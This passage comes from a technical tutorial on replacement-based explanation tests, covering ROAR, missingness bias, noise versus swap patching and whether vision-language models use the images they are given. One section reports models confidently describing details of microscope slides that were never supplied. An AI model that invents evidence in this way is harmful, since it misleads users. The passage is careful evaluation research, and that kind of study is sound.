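To correct for this, they keep the highest-scoring pixels, replace the rest and measure how much accuracy remains. To save time, they start from the original network and retrain only its last layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the other layers stay frozen, the result also reflects the original network more closely.

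On three small image datasets, the three gradient-based methods that Cai and colleagues tested again did worse than random under ROAR. Under their new test, which keeps the top pixels instead, integrated gradients consistently came first. They regard this as a success because there are theoretical reasons to favour integrated gradients. But if we could already identify the best method from theory, we would have little need for a benchmark. On a vision transformer called Swin, integrated gradients did no better than random under the new test, which they blame on the method rather than the test.

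Keeping the top pixels can also mislead, because their positions can encode the network's prediction. Carter and colleagues' experiment with 5% of the pixels has the same weakness. Freezing most of the network probably makes this information harder to use, but the network might still use it.

### If the replacement caused the change, why object?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs is too weak. A replacement test runs one fixed model on two inputs that differ only in the replaced parts, so the replacement must have caused any change in the output. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

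Hase and colleagues call explanations based on unfamiliar inputs "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information from what people think they convey. Readers assume that an explanation describes what the model learned from data, but the output on an unfamiliar input depends largely on the random starting values, the order of the training examples, and the tendencies built in by the designer's choices.

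Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The tester replaces the word with a mask token, so the altered input is always a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training data. If the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and happens to give the mask token 0.90, the importance of "superb" is 0.05. Another training run could produce a model that agrees with the first on every word but gives the mask token 0.20, which would make the importance 0.75.

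Each of these numbers is correct for its own model, but the data didn't determine either one, so neither is evidence of how the model learned to treat "superb".

To find out which replacements stay closest to what a model was trained on, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on two tasks: judging whether one sentence supports another, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared the models' accuracy with each replacement.

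| How the tokens were removed | Result |
|---|---|
| The model can't attend to them | among the two best |
| A mask token replaces them | among the two best |
| Deletion, so the text gets shorter | up to 4.72 points below the best for RoBERTa on film reviews |
| An embedding of zeros replaces them | up to 10.45 points below the best for BERT on film reviews |
| A language model fills them in, with outputs averaged | often more than 10 points below the best |

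Both models learned language by filling in masked words, so the mask token may work less well in models trained to predict the next word.

The last row is surprising, because plausible words should produce the most natural texts. The likely reason is that accuracy is a poor measure of familiarity here. If a language model rewrites 80% of a review, the result may be a natural review with the opposite sentiment, and a classifier that labels the new sentiment correctly gets marked wrong. The comparison is more convincing among the four methods that don't add new words.

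### Training on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label and between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the method of removing tokens almost stopped mattering.

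Training on incomplete texts also changed the measured reliance. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, researchers used random search to look for the tokens whose removal lowered a model's confidence most. Removing those tokens lowered confidence by an average of 55.78 points for ordinary models and 31.62 points for models trained on incomplete texts.

Hase and colleagues also searched for small kept sets that preserve the model's confidence. On the sentence pairs, the best sets for ordinary models raised confidence by 1.54 points. After the new training, the best sets lowered it by 15.38 points. They explain that on unfamiliar inputs it is easier to find a set that pushes a model's confidence to 0 or 1. A small set may therefore seem sufficient for an ordinary model partly because a nearly empty text is an unfamiliar input.

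The difference may not all be distortion, because a model that trains on incomplete texts may learn to rely less on any single word. This remedy has an advantage over ROAR because the developer can deploy the new model, so the model that people explain is the one that makes the decisions. An outside tester with a finished model can't use this remedy, and Hase and colleagues don't guarantee that it removes all influence of the random seed.

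### When blank patches look like a crossword

Unfamiliar inputs can bias predictions toward particular classes as well as make them erratic. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and had a ResNet50 classify the results. With half of the patches gone, the labels were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". When they randomly blacked out patches in a picture of a flatworm, the network labelled it "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares resembles.

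Jain and colleagues call this *missingness bias*. Even when they removed the least relevant patches first, the labels changed quickly. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

The bias also made explanations from LIME unreliable, because LIME works by switching patches off. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different colours in place of the missing patches. For each pair of colours, the lists of most important patches agreed hardly better than random lists would. They then blacked out the patches that an explanation ranked highest, to see how often the predicted label changed. It changed about equally often whether they used the ResNet's own explanations, explanations from a second training run or a different type of network, or random ones.

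For a better test they turned to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each one as a token with a position attached. The tester can simply drop the tokens of the unwanted patches, so nothing has to fill the hole. The labels then stayed spread across the classes. The network's own explanations also changed its labels faster than any of the alternatives, followed by those of the second training run. (Its explanations agreed across all eight colours too, but that was guaranteed, because dropping a token involves no colour.)

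The ResNet also improved after retraining with half of the patches blacked out at random, whereas retraining made little difference to the transformer. Dropping tokens is therefore a good first choice where the model allows it. Painting patches black can still mislead the tester, even when the model is a transformer. The brain-scan classifier that switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant regions is a vision transformer.

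### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues, who published that example, measure missingness bias by counting labels. Let p_c be the share of unaltered inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c the share after random replacement of components. The bias is the KL divergence between the two:

bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c).

Suppose a classifier labels half of the original scans "healthy" and half "tumor", but labels 90% of the altered scans "healthy". The bias is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

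The measure doesn't need correct labels, but it can miss errors. If half the predictions were "healthy" and half "tumor", a replacement that swapped every prediction would leave the totals unchanged, and the bias would be zero. The bias can also be positive when the model isn't at fault. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and the replacement removes all information without leaving a trace. The best guess is then "healthy" every time, which gives a bias of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. So a shift towards the most common class can be a sensible response to missing information, unlike a shift towards "crossword puzzle".

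To remove the bias, Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and adjust its scores. If z is the list of m class scores, the corrected list is

z′ = W · z + b,

where W is an m × m table of numbers and b is a list of m. They choose W and b so that the corrected output for an altered input matches the label the model gave to the original. For two classes this means finding six numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. They recommend a separate correction for each share of replaced components, because the bias depends on how much is missing.

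Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. The bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009 on one image dataset and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one table. Retraining still did better on the brain scans, and for two of the tables, the tree-based model's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse. After the brain-scan classifier was corrected, LIME and SHAP explanations were better at finding the parts of a scan that preserve its predictions. The researchers conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial effect in the outputs rather than a deep fault in how the model represents its inputs.

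*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) also corrects outputs, but it divides all the scores by a single number, called a temperature, that depends on how much of the input is altered. This makes the model's confidence more accurate but can't change which score is highest, so a scan wrongly labelled "healthy" would keep that label.

### Whether a corrected output still describes the model

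Sridhar and colleagues themselves write that their correction "fundamentally alters" the classifier. Whether that matters depends on why the scores moved.

Suppose a model gives each scan a score that is positive for "tumor" and negative for "healthy". An unaltered scan scores +2. Black patches lower the score by 3 wherever they are, and covering the tumor lowers it by another 4 because that removes real evidence.

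| Scan | Original score | With 3 added | With 6 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant corner covered | −1 | +2 | +5 |
| Tumour covered | −5 | −2 | +1 |

Adding 3 exactly cancels the effect of the patches, so the test correctly shows that the corner is replaceable and the tumour is not.

But the fitting procedure doesn't distinguish the part of a drop caused by the patches from the part caused by losing real evidence. It fits the correction to restore the original label, so undoing either one improves the fit. If most of the scans used for fitting show tumours, and covering parts of them removes 3 points of evidence on average, the correction may add 6. The model then labels the scan with the tumour covered as "tumor" again, and the tumour seems replaceable. A method fitted to make altered inputs produce the original label will tend to make components look replaceable.

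If W is invertible and the tester applies the same correction to both outputs, the corrected scores differ exactly when the original scores do. The correction then can't create or hide a dependence, though it can change the dependence's size and the resulting label. This no longer holds if the tester compares an uncorrected output with a corrected one, or uses a different correction for each share of missing components. It is safer to use one correction and compare inputs with equal shares replaced. For example, the tester can compare an input that has the suspected region covered with inputs that have random regions of the same size covered.

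Both versions are worth reporting. The uncorrected output is what the model returns for the altered picture, and the corrected output estimates what it would return if covering a region left no trace.

### Noise or another word

Whether researchers replace parts of a language model's input with noise or with realistic text affects what they conclude about the model's internal workings. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The other swaps in a similar phrase, such as "The Colosseum". They then restored a few layers at a time to their values from the original prompt and measured how much this helped the model recover the right answer.

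An influential 2022 study used noise and concluded that the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it was hardly noticeable when they swapped one landmark for another. The peak was two to five times higher with noise.

Part of this gap may arise because the swap removes less information than noise does. The Colosseum is also a landmark in a European capital, so the swap preserves that information, while noise destroys it along with the landmark's identity. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden", which reveals the parts of a model that distinguish the two but not those that deal with political leaders in general. The swap's lower peak could therefore mean that there was less to restore.

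Zhang and Nanda looked for more direct evidence that noise disrupts the model. In the prompt about John and Mary, in which John gives someone a book, certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads switch to "John" in the same pattern. Adding noise to the second "John" splits their attention between the names, 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

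The split by itself proves little, because noise hides which name occurs twice, and a head that works properly should then not strongly favor either name. A second experiment is more persuasive. Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that control which name the copying heads avoid. After a swap, this brought back the full difference between the two names' logits (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery). After noise it brought back only 0.49, so the copying heads didn't fully recover even with the correct input from those earlier heads. One early head that normally helps also appeared to do harm under noise.

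They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping produced a sharper peak than noise did. They recommend swapping where possible and using noise when no similar phrase has the same number of tokens.

Most researchers seem to have followed this advice. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise had fallen out of use, partly because slightly weaker noise sometimes lets the model recover the right answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses pairs of prompts with different facts. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies networks that find formulas for data, rejects both zeros and noise and uses averages or values from related inputs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, generates the second prompt automatically, checks that a swapped word is still a single token,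 and warns the user if the two prompts have the same answer.

Image researchers face a similar choice between plain deletion, which creates artefacts, and retraining, which often takes too much computation. *H-Sets* (2026) rejects deletion and the retraining method ROAR for these reasons. It uses ROAD, which fills the gaps with values estimated from the rest of the image plus some noise.

But realistic prompts don't guarantee realistic values inside the model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two internal values fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Copying the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that enough copying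 of this kind will produce states outside almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the values being copied.

They also found such departures with three common methods in real networks, but a departure doesn't always make the result wrong. For example, if the later layers use only the sum of two internal values, moving from (1, 1) to (3, −1) doesn't affect the output. A departure is dangerous when it activates a pathway the model never uses on ordinary inputs. That pathway may even produce the answer the researcher predicted, so the experiment seems to confirm the hypothesis for the wrong reason.

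### Checks that reveal distortion

The simplest check is to repeat the test with a second kind of replacement and see whether the two results agree more than they would by chance. A 224 × 224 image has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and two random lists of 20 patches share about two on average. If the top 20 patches found by replacing with black and the top 20 found by replacing with noise share only three or four, the lists mostly reflect the replacements. The second replacement should have different faults from the first. Grey and black squares both add sharp edges, so a network that responds to edges could give the same wrong answer with both.

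The tester can replace random components in many inputs and list the labels the model gives most often. This takes only a few hundred runs and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. With a thousand classes, the list is more useful than the KL divergence, which becomes infinite if the model gives any altered input a label it gave none of the originals. With few classes, the tester can compute the divergence between two random halves of the unaltered inputs to see how large it gets by chance.

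A measure of distance from the data can flag individual inputs. One option is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural examples. It takes correlations into account: for two thermometers that nearly always agree, readings of (2, 2) have a distance of 2.0, while (2, −2) has a distance of 12.6, although each reading is ordinary on its own.

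*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score the answers of other models, applies this distance to internal values and by default flags anything above 2. That threshold is too low for long lists of values, because a typical natural example with 100 normally distributed values has a distance of about 10. A better threshold is a distance that nearly all natural examples fall below, measured on examples that weren't used to estimate μ and Σ. Grant and colleagues use a similar baseline, comparing natural states with other natural states.

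The library also labels a flagged change as harmful if it moves the output by at least 10% of the original difference. But real reliance also produces large effects, so the label alone can't show that the effect is spurious. The label is still a reason to repeat the test with a more natural replacement.

A tester who can train the model can address Hase and colleagues' objection directly by training it several times with different random seeds. Suppose ten copies agree on 95% of ordinary inputs but on only 40% of the altered ones. The data evidently didn't determine how the model treats the altered inputs, so a result from any one copy is weak evidence of what it learned. The comparison with ordinary inputs matters because well-trained copies can also differ in what they rely on. If the copies agree on the altered inputs too, the seed is probably not responsible for the result, but their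 agreement wouldn't reveal a bias they all share, such as associating black squares with crosswords.

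## A full test: does a model use the image it is given?

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text, usually a question, and answers in words. Researchers compare these models by their accuracy on large sets of questions about pictures. The text alone may be enough to answer some of these questions. For example, anyone who reads "What colour is the banana?" can answer "yellow" without a picture. A high score may therefore be weaker evidence that a model interprets pictures well than readers tend to assume. Because the picture is one part of the input, replacing it with noise can show how much the model relies on it.

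### Setting up the test

"The model uses the image" can mean three things, and testing each one requires a different replacement. The first, a weak claim, is that some change to the image changes some answer. The second is that the answer to a question about an object depends on the part of the image that shows the object. The third, which people who compare benchmark scores usually care about, is that the score comes from the images and would fall sharply without them.

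In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tried many replacements for the image on seven open models. Their main test used 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is in a photograph. The correct answer was "yes" for 149 of them. For example, a question might ask whether a photograph of a baseball player wearing a glove contains a baseball glove. The table lists their replacements, and its last two rows show two that other researchers have used.

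| Replaced part | Replacement | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| three quarters of the image tokens | nothing | yes |
| three quarters of the picture | black | yes if the glove is still visible, otherwise uncertain |
| whole picture | black | no |
| whole picture | a blend with strong noise | uncertain |
| the glove's own pixels | black | uncertain, but the outline remains |
| a rectangle around the glove | black | uncertain |
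| the glove | a different object | no |
| whole picture | another photograph | no, unless it also shows a glove |
| whole picture | nothing | none, because the picture is missing |

The last column affects how to interpret an unchanged answer. A "yes" is an error if the glove has turned into something else, but it may be a reasonable guess if a black rectangle covers the glove.

The tester can record the model's answer, its output probabilities, or its accuracy over all questions. The baseline for accuracy is a model that always answers "no", which gets 151 of these 300 questions right, or 50%. As two other controls, the tester can run the unaltered input again, if the model samples its answers, and cover an unimportant area the same size as the object.

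### Removing most of the picture

An encoder turns the picture into a list of tokens, typically 576, and passes them to the language model. Lan and colleagues deleted tokens at random before they reached the language model. With 75% of the tokens deleted, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B lost only about 3 points of accuracy on POPE. Two larger models did slightly better with 25% of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

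This shows that the models don't need every token, but not much more. When 75% of tokens are deleted at random, an object that occupies 20 tokens loses all of them only about 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). Lan and colleagues also point out that the encoder may have mixed information between patches by this stage.

They therefore also altered the picture itself. Blackening the top half and the bottom-left quarter lowered POPE accuracy from 94–98% to 76–81%. They consider this a small drop for such severe damage, but half of the questions ask about objects that aren't in the photograph, and covering the photograph doesn't make "no" wrong, so accuracy can't be expected to fall in proportion to the damage. In a version of the test with a third option, "unknown", and three quarters of the picture black, Qwen3-VL-4B still answered correctly for 97% of the absent objects, but its accuracy on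 the objects that were present fell from 93% to 59%.

Some of the models don't accept a question without an image, so this study used a black image for its "no image" condition. Accuracy fell to 50–57%, which Lan and colleagues describe as near chance, but most of the models weren't guessing. In the version with three options, five of the seven never answered "yes", and a sixth almost never did. "No" is the right answer to whether a black image contains a glove, but the study counted it as an error if the original photograph contained one.

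Nearly every "yes" from these six models became a "no", even though the questions hadn't changed, so these models don't answer POPE from the text alone. The test doesn't show how they would answer with no picture, because they were still given a black one.

The results differed on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that also require general knowledge. The models still scored 38–51% when given a black picture. Guessing would give about 25%, since these questions normally offer four options, so the text must have helped.

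### Covering or swapping the object

To test whether the models rely on the object itself, Lan and colleagues used automatic tools to find and outline the object in each photograph. They then blacked out either the object's own pixels or the whole rectangle around it. In a further test, they used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one. They checked the results by hand and kept 117 of the edited photographs. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" on POPE when the original photograph contained the object.

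| Model | Original | Object black | Rectangle black | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Blackening only the object's pixels leaves a silhouette, so a model could still recognize a glove by its shape. This alone could explain many of the "yes" answers in the second column. The rectangle hides the outline too, and it lowered the rate of "yes" answers further for every model. Lan and colleagues attribute the remaining "yes" answers to the surrounding scene, which is plausible. Relying on the scene isn't necessarily a fault, since a person who saw a catcher crouching behind home plate with a black rectangle over one hand would probably also answer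 "yes" to a glove.

Swapping the object rules out this explanation, because the correct answer is now "no". The models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Nearly all of them answered "no" to the same kind of question about a black picture, so these errors probably come partly from the rest of the scene and not only from the wording of the question. An unrelated photograph would be a fairer comparison, because a black picture is itself strong evidence that the object is absent.

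The size of the effect also depends on the questions. The black rectangle lowered the rate for Qwen3-VL-32B from 96% to 74% on POPE, but from 83% to 28% on MME, another benchmark. Testing on POPE alone would have greatly understated how sensitive this model can be to the object.

### The same answer with less support

An answer can stay the same while the evidence for it weakens. Lan and colleagues measured this with the margin

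Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

which is positive when the model favours "yes". They calculated it for photographs that originally contained the object.

| Picture | Mean margin | Equivalent odds of "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 |
| object's pixels black | 2.20 | 9 to 1 |
| rectangle black | 1.14 | 3 to 1 |
| object swapped | 1.05 | 3 to 1 |
| all black | −0.14 | 0.9 to 1 |

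Blackening the object's pixels lowered the margin in 86% of cases, though most answers remained "yes". The margins show that the models use the object, but the "yes" answers after a swap show that they also rely on something else.

The "unknown" option was meant for cases where a model couldn't determine the answer. When three quarters of the picture was black, no model chose it more than 9% of the time. When the picture was a blend of one quarter photograph and three quarters noise, Gemma-3-12B chose it 78% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 81%. Of the other five models, four hardly ever chose it and one chose it 16% of the time.

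These two models can therefore answer "unknown", but only some kinds of damage make them do so. Neither ever did when the whole picture was black. Noise also pushed Gemma's remaining answers in the opposite direction from black. When it still gave a definite answer under strong noise, it always answered "yes", whether or not the object was there, which is an example of missingness bias.

The form of the question matters too. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to every object question about a black picture, but when it was asked to describe the picture, 95.5% of its descriptions mentioned at least one object that wasn't there.

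### Leaving the picture out

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture, then gave them to models without the picture and without saying it was missing. One question asked what tissue was on a microscope slide. GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, and both described details of the nonexistent slide. Averaged over all subjects, the models described missing pictures without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most of them.

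They also ran four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average, each model kept 70–80% of its accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

This ratio overstates what the text contributes, because some correct answers are lucky. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model scores 65% with the scans, tossing a coin would already "keep" 77% of that. A fairer measure subtracts the accuracy c expected from random choice:

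share kept above chance = (A₀ − c) / (A₁ − c),

where A₁ is the accuracy with pictures and A₀ the accuracy without them. Asadi and colleagues give enough counts to calculate this for three benchmarks. MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) offer five options, and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) offers four.

| Benchmark and model | With pictures | Without | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
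|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The corrected shares are lower but still substantial, so models can earn a good part of these scores without the pictures. The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without pictures, and adding them raised its accuracy by 39.9 points. The claim also fails for the same model on MicroVQA.

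A system may use a picture even if its outputs don't change when the picture is removed, because the text and the picture may each be enough for the answer, like the two inputs of an OR gate. Asadi and colleagues suggest that such a system isn't basing its reasoning on the picture, but this doesn't follow from the unchanged outputs.

Better evidence comes from B-Clean, their method for cleaning a benchmark, which drops every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the picture. This left 428 of the 1,730 questions on MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1 had answered all 428 wrongly without the pictures, but it answered 67.1% of them correctly with the pictures. Some answers would change on a second run even without the pictures, but hardly that many, so GPT-5.1 clearly relies on the pictures for many of these questions.

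On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% of the 240 remaining questions right, below the 20% expected from random choice. This score is not a good measure of its ability to interpret microscope pictures, because the cleaning keeps questions for which the text leads models to wrong answers. The cleaning also removes many questions by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8³, or about 51%, so nearly half of the questions would be removed even if the text contained no clues.

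### Announcing that the picture is missing

To find questions that don't need a picture, benchmark designers often tell a model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silently removing the picture for GPT-5.1. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was more accurate with silent removal in 23 of 30 subjects and less accurate in five. Screening by guessing therefore misses some questions that a model can answer without the picture.

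They suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as if a picture were present, and that it then picks up patterns it doesn't use when guessing. The experiment can't establish this, because the two prompts differ in several ways. Besides stating that the picture is missing, the added text includes a request for a reason, and it comes after an instruction to answer based on that picture. A useful control would be to add a request for a reason without mentioning the picture.

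The benchmark's name in the prompts was another possible clue. Including it raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without pictures on two benchmarks, possibly because the model's training data contained their questions or similar ones.

ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that can't process images on 100,000 of these questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it did better than all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers before this training.

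This shows that the wording of the questions and options contains strong clues to the answers. The other models may not use those clues, since they were trained differently and did worse than the text-only model.

### Why another benchmark gives the opposite result

A few months after *Mirage*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) reported in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that models nearly always fail without the picture. They collected 540 pictures from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each one. Three of the four drew on the original question or on simpler questions about the picture, and the fourth was based on the picture alone. Without the pictures, six open models answered between 1% and 9% of the questions correctly. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy, for example, fell from 56.8% to 6.1% on one of the four sets of questions.

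The new questions can't be the main reason for this difference, because the original questions gave almost the same result. The six models answered 40–69% of them correctly with the picture and 5–9% without it.

The answer format is a more likely explanation. In *Mirage*, the models mostly chose from two to five options, so random guessing would score 20–50%, and the options can contain clues. Singla and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer matched a reference answer. Without options, a model is unlikely to guess the right number in a chart. The models may also have declined to answer when there was no picture, which counts as wrong. In that case, a score near zero doesn't show whether they could have guessed well.

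The two studies also tested different models. Singla and colleagues included newer proprietary models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but, to limit costs, tested them only with the pictures. Their claim that textual knowledge can't answer these questions therefore holds at most for six fairly small models. Giving the same model the same questions with and without answer options would show how much of the disagreement comes from the format.

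They also interpret the lower accuracy on the new questions as a sign that models rely on text, but the new questions are probably just harder. Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, scored 49.8% on the original questions and 10.0% on those written from the picture alone. Without the picture, it got only 5.2% of the original questions right, so text can account for very little of the 40-point drop.

In *See First, Answer Later*, Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026) compared two benchmarks using the same model, a version of Qwen2-VL-2B, and the same replacements. This makes the influence of the questions easier to see. The table shows the share of the model's accuracy that remained after replacement.

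| Altered picture | ChartQA (reading charts) | GQA (everyday scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| blurred | 8% | 84% |
| partly noise | 75% | 87% |
| pure noise | 6% | 53% |

The model's accuracy with clean pictures was 52% on both ChartQA and GQA. The ChartQA results alone would suggest that it depends almost entirely on the picture, and the GQA results alone that it doesn't need the picture half of the time. Blur affects the two so differently because it erases the numbers and labels in a chart but leaves a street scene recognisable.

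Liu and colleagues used these shares to check a training method intended to make models rely more on pictures. After training, the share of accuracy kept on blurred charts fell from 8.4% to 7.4%, which they count as stronger reliance. But the share fell because accuracy on clean charts rose from 51.88% to 58.96%, while accuracy on blurred charts stayed at 4.4%. The gain depends on a clear picture, since it disappears when the charts are blurred. The lower share doesn't show that the model stopped using text for questions it could already answer.

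The most capable models in these tests without pictures were GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and their close relatives, all from 2025. Their successors may behave differently. Better training could teach them to report a missing picture, but knowing more would help them answer without one.

### Another picture with a known answer

Blank, noisy and missing pictures all have the problem that a model may react to the damage. Pairing the question with an ordinary photograph from another example avoids this. The test of sentence pairs in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* uses the same idea. The general procedure, called the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, works for any task whose input has two parts:

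1. Run the model on the original pairs and keep those where its answer is something other than the default, such as "neutral", "false" or "no answer".
2. Replace one part with the same part of a randomly chosen example.
3. Run the model again and record whether the answer changes.
4. Repeat with five random replacements per pair and report the share of changed answers.

As with the sentence pairs, a model that uses both parts should change its answer, because two randomly paired parts almost never belong together. Pairs whose correct answer was already the default are not useful, because the default would usually still be correct after the replacement.

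One of the datasets contains statements about two photographs, such as "There is a smartphone in the right image". If the photographs are replaced with those from another example, the statement should be false. In a check of 50 new pairs per dataset, the correct answer changed in 96% of cases for this dataset and 92% for VQA 2.0, a set of questions about single pictures. A model that always uses the image might therefore score only about 92% on VQA 2.0, so scores there should be compared with 92% rather than 100%.

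To apply the test to POPE, one would keep the questions the model answered with "yes" and attach a random photograph to each. This works well for questions about baseball gloves, which few photographs contain, but badly for questions about people. If 40% of the photographs show a person, "yes" remains correct for 40% of the new pairs. The tester therefore has to pick replacement photographs known not to show the object.

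The test also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to which parts of an input a model relies on. GPT-3 became less attentive as its prompt included more worked examples, even though its accuracy on ordinary test data improved.

A changed answer doesn't prove that a model uses the image, because a model that answers at random would also change its answers often. It helps to choose a replacement that makes a specific different answer correct. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) did this inside the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The model had to count the objects of a certain colour in one quarter of a synthetic picture. While it was writing out its reasoning, they replaced its stored information about the picture with that from a second picture, in which different colours made another count correct.

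When they did this before the model had written down the relevant colours, its answers shifted towards the count in the second picture, a number that general disruption would be unlikely to produce. When they did it afterwards, they found no such shift. As a control, they replaced the stored information with an identical copy, and the model produced exactly the same text in every case they checked.

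Osaka and colleagues also blocked the model's access to the picture at different stages. When the model gave only a short answer, blocking access while it processed the question reduced accuracy, but blocking access during the answer did not. By the time the answer began, the information had probably already passed into the model's representation of the question. A tester who blocked access only during the answer would have wrongly concluded that the picture didn't matter.

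A tester without access to the model's internals can apply the same idea to ordinary photographs. For example, the tester can ask how many dogs are in the picture, swap a photograph of two dogs for one of three, and count how often the answer becomes "three".

### Choosing the next replacement

Most of the results above have more than one explanation, and a further replacement can often separate them.

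| Result | Possible explanations | Next replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy survives the loss of most image tokens | the remaining tokens are enough; the text is enough | another photograph |
| Every answer becomes "no" with a black picture | the model correctly finds no object; "no" is its default | an unrelated photograph that contains the object |
| "Yes" remains after the object turns black | the outline or the scene gives the object away | a black rectangle, then a different object |
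| "Yes" remains after a swap | the scene outweighs the object; the edit left traces | the new object in an unrelated scene |
| Accuracy stays high with no picture | lucky guesses; clues in the options; memorised questions | a picture that makes a different option correct |
| Accuracy is near zero with no picture | the questions need the picture; the model declines to guess | no picture again, but with answer options |
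| The answer changes with another photograph | the model relies on the picture; its answers are unstable | the original picture again, then one with a known different answer |
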